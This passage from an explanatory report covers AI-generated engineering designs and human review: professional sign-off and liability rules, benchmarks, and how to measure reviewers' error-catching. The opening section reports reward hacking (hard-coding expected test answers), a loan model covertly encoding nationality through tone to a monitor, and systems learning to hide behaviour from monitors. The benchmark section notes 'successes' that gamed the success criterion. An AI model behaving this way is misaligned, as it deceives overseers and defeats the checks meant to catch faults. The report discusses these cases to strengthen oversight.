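MONA also prevents an agent from learning a good long-term strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns memorised answers. In January 2025 the team thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the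 time and recommended better monitoring first.

Approval also has to come from a prediction, not the actual outcome. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from each summary. The model writing the summaries soon learned to pass nationality to it through their tone.

This rule would be awkward in engineering, which the experiments did not cover. To judge a structure, a chip reviewer would normally have software finish the layout and measure its timing. Under MONA, that measurement couldn't count towards the reward for the structure, so the agent could learn which structures are slow only from the reviewer's predictions. Timing software is reliable enough that training on its results may be worth the risk. The case for MONA is stronger where the later check is easy to game, such as when the agent writes its own tests.

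Training against a reviewer also makes that reviewer less useful afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a system trained against a monitor may learn to hide the unwanted behaviour, as the loan model did, instead of stopping it. A team should therefore keep at least one check out of both training and the ranking of candidates. For the crossing, the traffic engineer could run a set of button-press sequences only on the design about to go to a human reviewer.

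## Who signs off and who is responsible

Automated reviewers can reduce 1,000 candidate designs to one, but someone still has to sign off on it. *Sign-off* is a recorded decision by an accountable person or body that a design may proceed. Software can't give it because it can't hold a licence, pay damages or answer to a disciplinary board.

### Dividing the review

Five parties usually share the review of an engineering design. For the pedestrian crossing, they might divide it like this:

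| Role | At the crossing | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The engineer who instructs the AI agent | Does the design meet the specification? |
| Independent checker | An engineer who took no part in the design | Do separate calculations and tests agree with it? |
| Accountable engineer | The licensed engineer who seals the drawings | Are the decisions sound, and can this engineer explain them? |
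| Client | The city's transport department | Is this what the city needs? |
| Outside body | A regulator or certification body | Does the design comply with the public rules? |

The engineer who instructs an AI agent takes on the designer's duties, including checking the agent's work before passing it on. The checker should start from the specification and do their own calculations to avoid repeating the agent's misreadings. The client must settle questions of validation. The outside body often examines only selected documents, so its approval doesn't replace the other checks.

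Splitting the work can leave gaps in responsibility. If one engineer is responsible for the signal posts and another for the cabinet, nobody may be responsible for the crossing as a whole. One engineer should be accountable for the complete design.

The engineer who seals a design also needs real control over it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) objects when public agencies make most of the design decisions and then expect an outside engineer to seal the drawings. It considers this, at worst, unethical "plan-stamping". A client who generated a complete design with an AI tool and hired an engineer only to seal it would be asking for much the same thing.

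### Responsible charge in the United States

State boards license professional engineers in the US, and an engineer may seal a document only if they were in *responsible charge* of the work. Most states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them from these rules, so chips and machine parts rarely carry a seal. The rules matter mainly for buildings, bridges and public works such as the crossing.

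NSPE's *Responsible Charge* takes its basic definition of the term from a model law for the states, which defines it as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. In NSPE's view, the engineer must be actively involved from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings isn't enough if the engineer took no part in developing the design.

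The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* sets a more practical test. The engineer in responsible charge must be able to answer questions from a competent, licensed engineer in the same field, in enough detail to leave little doubt about their own technical knowledge. At the crossing, a colleague might ask why the clearance interval lasts eight seconds, or what happens when one supply wire breaks. The engineer in charge has to show that they made the decisions or reviewed and approved them. This rule doesn't mention AI, but it leaves more room for AI-generated work than NSPE's definition does.

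California also lets a second engineer take over a project when the first is unavailable, provided that the second exercises the same control and accepts responsibility for the decisions. An engineer might try to adopt an AI-generated design in the same way, but would have less to rely on. The first engineer generally remains responsible for their own work and may be able to explain it, whereas an AI tool has no responsibility for the design and its explanation may not match it.

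### What professional bodies advise on AI

Professional bodies agree that the engineer stays responsible, but they differ on how well the engineer must understand the AI system's output. In *Policy Statement 573* (2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) stated that AI can't be accountable for a design or replace a licensed engineer's judgement. ASCE (2025) also warned that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to work beyond their competence.

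The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other software. Engineers may use it in fields where they are already competent, but must review the results for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted principles. The board concluded that its existing rules were adequate. Florida has a simpler rule, the Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), which makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use.

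The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) goes much further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The engineer must oversee all the input data and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. It isn't clear what "reproduce" covers. An engineer can recalculate the stress in an AI-designed signal post by hand, but can't repeat a search through thousands of candidate shapes that way. If the board means the search as well, the guidelines would rule out many of the designs that make AI worth using.

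In 2025, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state boards, adopted a position between these two. Under it, engineers should check AI output independently before using it and document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed this statement on to its engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it was not part of Idaho law or rules.

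NSPE would extend responsibility to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety. In its position statement on AI, NSPE calls for these people to meet the standards of professional licensure. It is debatable whether a tool that only proposes designs has a "direct" impact.

A New Jersey bill would have the state write a model policy on generative AI for its licensing boards to adapt. According to Mondaq's *One AI Policy, Dozens Of Professions*, the bill was introduced in March 2026 and had not passed either chamber at the time of writing. The article points out that a policy broad enough for both doctors and engineers may give neither much guidance.

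Liability and client contracts give engineering firms their own reasons to be careful with AI. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), by the research arm of ACEC, a trade association for engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, public clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. The legal and insurance specialists expected liability to come from relying on AI output without proper review, rather than from using AI itself. A couple of participants said that some public clients now put terms on AI use, disclosure or approval in their contracts. The institute chose participants for their range of perspectives, so the study can't show how common these views are.

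### An ethics case on AI-generated plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which gives advisory opinions, considered such a case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The NSPE newsletter PE Matters (2025) announced it that September.

An environmental engineer had to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure and write a report on a groundwater contaminant there. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer used AI software to draft the report and an AI drafting tool, new to the market, to produce the plans. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

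The board drew on two of its earlier opinions. It had accepted in one that engineers could seal drawings made with computer-aided design, and had found in the other that it was unethical for an engineer to offer design services in an unfamiliar field with the help of a CD-ROM. It compared AI to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

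The board found that the engineer had kept the report under their direction and control because they were competent and had checked it thoroughly. But it also found that the engineer had acted unethically by uploading the client's information without permission and omitting technical citations. The board reasoned that entering the information into an open-source AI tool amounted to making it public. This reasoning seems too broad, since an engineer can run open-source software privately on their own computer.

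Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but the board concluded that the engineer had sealed them without maintaining responsible charge over the tool and its output. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the board's view of the report, for which it accepted a thorough check of a finished draft. In faulting the engineer over the plans, it cited NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing finished documents is not enough. The board therefore didn't settle whether the plans would have been acceptable if the engineer had checked them as thoroughly as the report and corrected every fault.

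The opinion is also inconsistent on disclosure. The discussion says AI shaped the work so much that the engineer should have disclosed it under the rule on giving credit to others. The conclusion says engineers don't have to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it, but advises them to consider doing so. Given this inconsistency, telling the client is the safer course.

### Records that let others trace a decision

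An engineer who claims to have been in responsible charge may have to prove it years later. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* already requires engineers to keep records showing that they supervised their subordinates regularly and effectively. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article on architects' use of AI, explains that after a failure, an investigator works back through such records to find out how the fault entered the design and who had a duty to catch it.

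For the wiring of the crossing's cabinet, the record might contain:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Wiring drawing, issue 5, with a hash of the file |
| Inputs | Specification issue 3, the netlist and the cabinet dimensions |
| Tool and settings | The model's version, the full prompt, the instruction to save wire, and any checks that someone switched off |
| Reason | Each board needs its own wire from the inlet, because one broken wire must not disable both |
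| Decision | The checker's findings, the accountable engineer's name, the date and any conditions |
| Later changes | Issue 6 moves the relay; the checker has traced the supply wires again |

A *hash* is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing the drawing changes the code, so the builder can use it to confirm they have the approved version. The record should include the tool's output as well as the prompt, because a language model may produce a different design from the same prompt, and the supplier may withdraw the model.

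Opinions differ on how detailed the records should be. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors wants comprehensive records of data inputs, processing methods, tool assessments and validation. Participants in the ACEC Research Institute's study generally didn't think firms should document every interaction with AI. They cared more about recording the engineer's judgement, such as which of the tool's assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected.

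A firm can do both with little extra work if software saves the prompts and settings automatically and the engineer writes only the reasons. The engineer should write these personally when making the decision. A language model could later produce a convincing justification for the shared supply wire, but that justification wouldn't show why the engineer had approved the wire.

Limiting an AI tool's sources makes its advice easier to trace. In Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Practical applications of AI in engineering design*, two engineers from the consulting firm IMEG describe a chatbot that answers only from the firm's own reviewed material. They don't report how often the chatbot is wrong.

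### Aircraft electronics, medical devices and tall buildings

In some industries, official rules set the stages of review and give an outside body a say in whether the design goes ahead.

| Setting | Stages | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne electronic hardware | Planning, design, verification, final package | The company's own reviewers, then the aviation authority or its representatives |
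| Medical devices in the US | Design stages that the manufacturer sets in advance | The manufacturer; the regulator inspects its records and examines many devices before sale |
| Higher-risk buildings in England | Before construction and before occupation | The client's project team, then the Building Safety Regulator |

**Airborne electronic hardware.** The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-254, guidance that the standards body RTCA published in 2000, as a way to show that electronic hardware is safe to fly. The guidance covers design from requirements through conceptual and detailed design to implementation. Hardware is classified from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Four audits, called *stages of involvement*, cover the plans, the design, the verification and the final package. At Levels A and B, the verification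 must be independent of the designer.

DO-254 has no separate route for AI-generated designs, but it does cover design tools. If the company independently assesses a tool's output, it doesn't need to assess the tool any further. Otherwise it may have to qualify the tool, which would be difficult for a language model whose answers vary. A system that skips levels would create a bigger problem at the design audit, because the company has to trace the requirements through the design to the finished hardware. For Levels A and B, DO-254 calls for extra assurance. The methods it lists include formal proof and an architecture that contains the effects of a fault, as the crossing's monitor does.

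**Medical devices.** On 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of its quality rules for device makers with an international standard, ISO 13485. Clause 7.3, on design, applies to all medium- and high-risk devices and a few low-risk ones. The manufacturer must plan the design stages, record the inputs and outputs, hold reviews at suitable points, verify and validate the design, and control later changes. The record of each review must identify the design, the participants and the date.

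The old US rule required every design review to include someone who wasn't directly responsible for the stage under review. The ISO clause that replaced it requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but doesn't expressly require an independent person. Manufacturers that use AI would do well to keep including one. An AI-generated design goes through the same stages as any other. ISO 13485 also requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality system, which may include an AI design tool, in proportion to the risk.

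Higher-risk buildings in England are mainly residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Under rules that took effect in October 2023, construction can't begin until the Building Safety Regulator has approved the design at *gateway two*. This approval comes much later and is much fuller than the one for the AI-designed wind foundation, which covered only the concept. At *gateway three*, the regulator assesses the completed building before anyone moves in. The client must appoint a principal designer, who coordinates the design work so that the building complies with the regulations.

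The regime makes no exception for AI-generated designs, but its rules on changes could limit how teams use AI. After gateway two, the team has to log changes to the approved design, and major changes need the regulator's approval before the affected work can go ahead. An AI agent can redraw a building's pipework overnight, but if the new route passes through a fire-resisting wall, approval may take weeks.

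### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems while they are in use. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, notice problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

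Most engineering design tools will probably fall outside these rules. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that comes under certain EU product laws and requires third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk because of its intended use, and the listed uses include safety components in the operation of road traffic and the supply of electricity. An AI system that controlled the crossing's lights might therefore be high-risk, but a tool that only drew the wiring normally wouldn't be, because it never becomes part of the crossing. That could change if the tool also adjusted the controller after installation.

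The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Product-safety law can apply to the finished product even if the design tool isn't high-risk. The maker of an AI-designed industrial press must still assess its hazards, prepare technical documentation and meet the EU's safety requirements for machinery. Under new EU liability rules for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person generally has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that an AI system designed the defective part.

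### Can an engineer seal a design they couldn't have derived?

Some would say yes, because the public depends on the finished design, not on how someone arrived at it. One public infrastructure owner told the ACEC Research Institute that they cared only whether the answer was right, not whether engineers used AI. Engineers don't normally have to explain where an idea came from, and few could follow every step inside their finite-element software. If an engineer can check an AI-designed signal post against every load case using a method they understand, they can probably answer the questions California's test requires.

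However, a seal also attests to how the engineer did the work. *Seven Questions on AI* (2024), by the engineering firm SGH and the law firm Donovan Hatem, describes it as a statement that the sealed work was prepared by the engineer or under their direct supervision. AI can't legally make that statement because it isn't a person, and an engineer who first sees the design when it is finished can't honestly make it. Zana Raybon, who runs Florida's engineering board, raises the same doubt in *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025), asking whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced.

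A late check may also miss faults that the engineer would have noticed while working through the design. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told ASCE that if AI systems were right 98% of the time, the other 2% would be harder to find. The comparison with finite-element software is also weaker than it looks, because that software solves known equations for a shape and loads the engineer has chosen, whereas an AI design tool may choose the shape itself.

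The two sides partly mean different things by "derivation". An engineer must be able to justify a design, including its loads, materials, safety margins and operating conditions, but doesn't need to follow the search that led to it. Engineers can justify the signal post this way, but they couldn't have justified Thompson's evolved tone detector, because no model predicted its behaviour at other temperatures. A processor with four million unexplained gates has the same problem unless a proof covers the behaviour that matters.

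An engineer who reviews a design only at the end may not meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge, even if the design is fully justified. Staged review does much to solve this problem. An engineer who approved the requirements, chose the load cases, rejected earlier candidates and set conditions for later changes has taken part from start to finish, even if software did all the drawing.

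## How well reviewers catch errors and how oversight is tested

An engineer can approve every stage of a design and still miss its faults. To find out how often this happens, a team has to measure separately how often the AI system produces a faulty design and how many of the faults reviewers catch. Engineering benchmarks measure only the AI system.

### What engineering benchmarks test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Neema, Jha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-level scheme for evaluating AI systems that design physical products. The levels are adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. The paper's examples are about drones.

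| Level | Example question | How to score the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | What is the equation for a propeller's thrust? | Look it up |
| Understand | What are the propeller's dimensions in this design? | Compare with the design |
| Apply | How much does thrust rise if the propeller grows from 18 to 20 inches at the same speed? | Calculate it (about 52%) |
| Analyse | Why might the drone fail to lift 12 kg at 7,500 turns a minute? | Calculate the thrust, and simulate any proposed repair |
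| Create | Design a drone that carries 6 kg and hovers for at least 12 minutes | Check the limits and simulate the design |
| Reflect | Which of your assumptions explain the aircraft's poor climb at high altitude? | Often needs a human judge |

Benchmarks also need review, because their answer keys can contain errors. The model answer to the "Create" question recommends a 12,000 milliampere-hour battery and lists a current of 19–21 amperes for each of the four motors. The listed thrust is exactly what the drone needs to hover, so the current presumably applies to hovering too. Even at the low end of that range, 76 amperes in total, the battery would last nine and a half minutes, not the 12–14 minutes in the answer. An AI system that gave the same answer could get full marks from a judge who relied on the answer key.

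AI systems already score high on small chip-design tasks. In *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol in a program that decides when to test a design, repair it or start again. On VerilogEval v2, a set of 156 tasks, 93.1% of the final designs passed. On another set, RTLLM v2.0, the program raised the score from 81.3% to 86.7%. Other systems have scored as high as 97.5% on VerilogEval v2, but while working, the highest scorer used correct outputs from the benchmark's reference design, which a team designing something new wouldn't have.

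*Veri-Sure* (2026) warns that a model can do well on VerilogEval v2 by learning short, local patterns but still mishandle rare cases, delays and logic that depends on earlier events. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) tested nine models on ten designs, including encryption units. Several models wrote code that compiled but was incomplete or failed when software assembled the modules.

*HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) sets a much larger task. The agent receives a working program and decides which part to speed up. It then designs a circuit for that part, changes the program to use the circuit, and adds the circuit to a complete chip design that runs on an FPGA. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with seven of the ten programs, GPT-5.4 with five, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 with one each, and Kimi-K2.5 with none. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are probably out of date.

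Success in this benchmark means that the program still gives the right output. Three of the 14 successes added no hardware and made the program no faster, so they achieved none of the task's goals.

These scores don't measure whether a reviewer would catch the remaining errors. If an AI system designs 1,000 crossing controllers and gets 93.1% right, 69 have faults. One reviewer might catch 60 of them and another only 10, but the benchmark score would be the same. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to notice. In Tsai and colleagues' study, weaker models often failed because their code didn't compile, which software detects immediately. Opus 4.6's failures mostly appeared late, when the finished system froze or gave wrong numbers.

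### Four measures of a review

Suppose a reviewer examines 50 controllers, ten of which have one fault each. The reviewer objects to 12, seven faulty and five sound. The designers then change nine of the 12.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Escape rate | Faults missed ÷ faults present | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |
| False-alarm rate | Sound designs rejected ÷ sound designs reviewed | 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5% |
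| Review time | Hours spent reviewing and settling objections | 100 hours, or 2 per design |
| Change rate | Reviews that change the design ÷ all reviews | 9 ÷ 50 = 18% |

A reviewer who rejected every design would have an escape rate of zero, so the escape rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Measuring either rate requires knowing which designs are faulty. The change rate is easy to collect because it doesn't require this knowledge, but that also makes it hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the designs were good or that the reviewer barely looked at them.

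In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported 172 interventions, and the researchers could classify 149 of them. Of those 149, students modified the output in 51.0%, changed their prompt in 28.2%, asked for clarification in 13.4% and rejected the output in 7.4%. Students reported modifying the output in only about 8% of all 962 exchanges.

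The students rated 82% of the outputs as perfect, but the researchers didn't check those ratings independently, so the study can't provide an escape rate. In 74.4% of the students' interventions, the output didn't suit the task, for instance because it was too general or outside the project's scope. Only 16.9% involved an error. The students were therefore doing more validation than verification, though their course emphasised requirements and prototypes over programming.

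### Seeded-fault trials

In a *seeded-fault trial*, a team deliberately adds known faults to designs and counts how many the reviewers find. For the crossing, it could work like this:

1. An engineer collects several controller designs that have passed thorough checks.
2. The engineer adds a fault to some of them and leaves the rest unchanged. One might have a four-second clearance interval instead of eight, another two registers that read the button separately, and a third a supply wire shared by both boards.
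3. Tests or calculations confirm that each added fault matters.
4. Each reviewer receives a random mix of faulty and sound designs, with the usual documents, tools and time. The reviewers know that some designs may be faulty, but not which ones. Nobody sees two versions of the same design, because the difference would give the fault away.
5. A separate judge compares each report with the list of faults. A remark that "the timing needs attention" doesn't count as finding the short clearance interval.
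6. The team calculates the escape and false-alarm rates, then deletes the altered files so that nobody can build from them.

Small trials give very uncertain results. If reviewers miss 6 of 20 faults, the estimated escape rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If they miss 60 of 200, the interval narrows to about 24% to 37%.

The team can also use the result to estimate how many genuine faults remain. Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded faults, or 70%, and seven genuine ones. If genuine faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, there were about 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 genuine faults, and about three remain.

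That condition is hard to meet because people who invent faults tend to choose ones that people make, whereas about half the AI errors in the *EstRTL* study were ones a human engineer would hardly ever make. Faults taken from the AI system's own rejected designs are better, but somebody has already caught them, so the trial may still make reviewers look better than they are.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

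Two reviewers working separately can provide an estimate without any seeded faults. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 faults in the crossing's design, reviewer B finds 15, and ten are on both lists. A found ten of B's 15 faults, or two-thirds. If A found two-thirds of all the faults, then the total is:

N = (A's faults × B's faults) ÷ faults found by both = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Together, the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. With counts this small, the total could plausibly be as high as 36, which would leave 11.

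The formula assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a fault that A found than one that A missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. If the design has ten more faults visible only in a wiring drawing that neither reviewer received, their lists stay the same and the formula still gives 30, but the true total is 40 and 15 faults remain undetected.

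Obvious faults have a similar effect, because both reviewers find them and the overlap grows. Using two AI reviewers is particularly risky, because in Kim and colleagues' study of scientific papers, AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more often than human reviewers' did. The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on the wiring and B on the timing, they will find few of the same faults, even if together they find nearly every fault.

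### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Medicine offers a close equivalent of a seeded-fault trial. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If each incorrect rating counts as a missed AI error, the very experienced group had an escape rate of about 55%.

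Other experiments found much lower rates of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to judge tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments, experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. Time pressure didn't make experts more likely to abandon correct judgements, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it isn't an escape rate.

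In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a general public sample followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets were students, and the task wasn't engineering. The experiment also didn't measure whether people overlooked problems that the AI system had failed to mention, a situation engineers often face when reviewing a design.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A design review could discourage corrections in the same way if approval takes one click and an objection requires a written report.

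Some of this bias may come from the artificial tasks used in studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. The radiologists are an exception, so a team can't assume that professional experience will protect its reviewers from automation bias.

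It isn't clear how far these results apply to engineers. A design reviewer can usually recalculate a stress or run another simulation, which should make wrong advice easier to detect. But a chip or building design contains far more to check than a single image.

### Review load in software companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to human review at one software company as AI increased the amount of work. The study covered 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company reached this goal ten months later, and by then about 90% of the changes were labeled as AI-written.

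Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Yet the rates at which developers reversed or repaired accepted changes stayed flat.

The rates may have stayed flat because closer human review had been catching few faults, or because better code and automated review made up for its loss. Some faults may also not have surfaced yet. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations. Even at a flat rate, there are more faulty changes in total when the number of changes doubles.

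Automated review may not reduce the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined a survey with interviews of 24 developers who had a heavy review load. Developers said that AI review improved speed and quality, but those who used it were no less likely to report difficulty keeping up than those who did not.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined changes to more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so some of it may reflect who uses AI most. These rates measure only whether a review took place, not whether the reviewer would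 have noticed a fault.

### If the AI system is right 98% of the time

Dan Reynolds told ASCE that even 98% accuracy wouldn't justify letting AI control the whole design process. The 98% figure was hypothetical. In his firm's tests, an AI model scored about 70% on a professional engineering exam.

Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* that as errors become rarer, people will probably check less carefully, so each remaining error will be more likely to go unnoticed. They give no measurements to support this.

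A reviewer's objections are also less reliable when faults are rare. The table applies the earlier example's 30% escape rate and 12.5% false-alarm rate to 1,000 designs.

| | System right 80% of the time | System right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty designs | 200 | 20 |
| Faulty designs caught | 140 | 14 |
| Sound designs rejected | 100 | about 122 |
| Share of objections that are correct | 58% | 10% |
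| Faulty designs that get through | 60 | 6 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but about nine in ten objections to the better system's designs are mistaken. Designers may start to ignore the objections, and the reviewer may stop raising them.

Even so, fewer faulty designs get through. If the reviewer of the better system stopped checking, 20 faulty designs would get through, compared with 60 from the weaker system with a careful reviewer. Better accuracy lets more faulty designs through only if the escape rate rises by a larger factor than the fault rate falls. Going from 80% to 98% accuracy cuts faults by a factor of ten, and an escape rate of 30% can't rise tenfold because it can't exceed 100%. Going from 95% to 98% cuts faults by a factor of 2.5, so the gain would be outweighed if the escape rate rose from 30% to more than 75%.

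This comparison assumes the same number of designs and equally serious faults. A firm that produces ten times as many designs because they have become cheap could release more faulty ones in total. A few subtle structural faults could do more harm than many obvious drafting errors.

It also matters what the 98% refers to. If a design requires 100 independent decisions and the system gets each one right 98% of the time, only 13% of designs will be free of errors.

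Reynolds is probably right that each remaining error would be harder to find, but the total number of failures could still drop. His conclusion about autonomy also holds, because a careful reviewer in the example cuts the number of faulty designs that get through from 20 to six. At the costs used earlier to decide where to place reviews, checking a design with a 2% chance of a fault would save $24,000 and cost $20,000, so even a modest lapse in the reviewer's attention could make the review cost more than it saves. Adding seeded faults to routine reviews could help keep reviewers alert, as long as someone reliably removes the faults afterwards.

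### What a full evaluation covers

An escape rate shows how often a review fails but not why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for effective oversight, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. The paper is mainly about supervising AI systems in use, but the conditions also suit design review. The table applies them to the supply wire that the crossing's two boards share.

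| Condition | Question for the evaluation |
|---|---|
| The information is available | Did the reviewer receive the wiring drawing? |
| The reviewer notices the relevant sign | Did the reviewer see that both supplies run through one wire? |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | Did the reviewer realise that one break would disable both boards? |
| The reviewer is able to act | Did the reviewer have the skill, authority and willingness to stop the release? |
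| A suitable action is feasible | Was there still time to change the wiring at an acceptable cost? |

Each failure needs a different remedy. Training won't help a reviewer who never receives the wiring drawing, and a better drawing won't help one whose manager overrules every objection. Those running a seeded-fault trial should therefore track each fault until somebody corrects it, not just until a reviewer reports it.

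Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An evaluation should therefore weight faults by their consequences and count any harm that reviewers cause by changing a sound design. It should also cover how the organisation divides the work and whether its targets reward quick approval. When they applied their template to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other, which a trial that tests reviewers one at a time can't detect.

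### A trial of staged against end-only review

Staged review changes both when people see a design and which descriptions they see. A trial needs three groups to separate these effects:

| Group | When people review | What they receive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | After the specification, the structure and the layout | Each description when it is ready | Three reviews of 4 hours |
| End-only, full documents | Once, before release | All three descriptions | 12 hours |
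| End-only, final form | Once, before release | The layout and test results | 12 hours |

Comparing the staged group with the end-only group with full documents would show the effect of timing. Comparing the two end-only groups would show how much the readable descriptions help. All reviewers get the same total time, because otherwise a better result might come only from extra hours.

The researchers would randomly assign working engineers to a group that reviews the design in stages or to groups that review it only at the end. Every group would have the same AI agent and the same projects, with faults seeded in the specification, the structure and the layout. In the staged group, the agent would continue from whatever the reviewer approved. In the end-only groups, it would finish the design before anyone reviewed it. If a reviewer then found a fault in the specification, the agent would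 have to redo the later work, and the researchers would record the cost and delay.

At the end, judges who didn't know which group each design came from would run the same hidden tests on every design. They would report the escape rate separately for each kind of fault, because staged review might catch more mistakes in the specification but leave too little time to review the layout. They would also look for new faults that the agent introduced while making corrections.

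For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the escape rate from 40% to 25%, each group would need about 150 faults if every result were independent. They wouldn't be, because a careful reviewer tends to do well on every fault. With ten faults per reviewer and a modest correlation between one reviewer's results, each group would need about 30 reviewers, for a total of 90 engineers and 1,080 hours of review. Students would be easier to recruit, but they might miss faults that an experienced engineer would recognise, so the escape rates might not apply to professional teams.
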